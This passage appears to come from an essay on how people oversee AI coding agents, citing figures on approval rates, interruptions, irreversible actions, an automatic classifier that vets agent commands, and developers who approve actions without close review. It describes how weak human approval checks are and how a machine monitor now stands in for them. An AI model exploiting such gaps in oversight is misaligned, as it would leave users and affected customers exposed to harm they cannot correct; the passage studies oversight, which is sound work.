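Until recently, Claude Code asked its user by default to approve each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions behind them do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users no longer checking every step beforehand and instead stepping in when something goes wrong. In Scharre's terms, they give up some prediction and rely more on correction.

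The longest 0.1% of turns also grew, from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January, though half of all turns last under about 45 seconds. The increase was gradual, with no jump when a new model came out. Anthropic concludes that it came partly from growing trust, and that models could handle more autonomy than people give them.

If so, the constraint account is right about these machines, because people's reluctance to let them act alone limits them more than a lack of ability does. The evidence is suggestive at best. Anthropic compared the length of turns with an outside estimate of how long a human would need for the hardest tasks the model could do, and it acknowledges that the two measures aren't directly comparable. Anthropic also sells the agent. Outside data do confirm that users stay involved. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, found that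 people interrupted the agent or objected to its work after about half of their prompts.

Correcting an agent afterwards works only if someone can still undo the damage. Anthropic's models classified only 0.8% of the actions in a large sample as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But people had some part in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks and only 67% of those on complex ones, where agents are probably hardest to predict.

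Approving each action beforehand seems to be a weak check. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests and that a quarter of sessions start with the permission checks switched off. When the agent presents a whole plan, users reject it 39% of the time. Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and inserted one plainly dangerous command into each session. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so programmers might do better on code they care about.

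An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. In August 2026 Anthropic began making that check the default for most individual and team subscribers. One machine now vets the actions of another, and people see far fewer approval requests. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that an agent's autonomy can be a deliberate design decision rather than a result of its abilities. The new default is an example. Users can change it, but for those who don't, the company has decided how much the agent does without asking permission.

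### A fixed limit or a price

The spread of coding agents shows that many people will use unpredictable machines if they are useful enough, so the demand for predictability isn't a fixed limit. People seem to accept slower or more limited machines in exchange for predictability when a failure would be terrible, but not when the benefit is large and the mistakes are easy to undo. Aircraft software and coding agents fit this pattern well, and so do driverless taxis, which companies released without proof of their effect on deaths but restricted to certain streets.

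Many users, however, seem to deliberate less than the comparison suggests. Someone weighing the trade-off would check most carefully where the stakes were highest, but Wu and colleagues found that developers of systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm approved most kinds of action without close review more often than other developers did. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents.

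The kind of work also mattered little. Differences between developers explained 28% of the variation in how much independence they gave their agents, while differences between activities, such as planning and testing, explained only 2%. These figures come from developers' own reports, and the sample doesn't represent all developers. Still, they suggest that habit and temperament loosen the demand for predictability at least as much as any calculation of benefits does. Johnson and Noorman hold that people decide to trust a machine they can't predict. That fairly describes a company choosing a default setting, but a tired programmer who has approved dozens of requests that day may approve the next one without really deciding to trust the machine.

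The person who saves the effort may also not be the person harmed by the mistake. In *SWE-chat*, code that people left entirely to the agent introduced 0.47 security weaknesses per 1,000 lines, about four times the rate for code written by humans alone. Some of the harm will fall on customers whose data leak, who had no say in how closely anyone watched the agent. Airline passengers can't inspect an aircraft's software either, but a regulator does it for them before the aircraft flies. The demand for predictability is therefore likely to hold best where the people at risk, or somebody acting for them, can stop a machine from going into use.

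Many developers would give agents more freedom under certain conditions. When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade them, more than half of the answers described agents whose actions people could confine, observe or reverse. These conditions are less demanding than full predictability, because a user can meet them without knowing what the agent will do next. Meeting them still takes work, and only 20% of the developers said that they logged or audited what their agents did.
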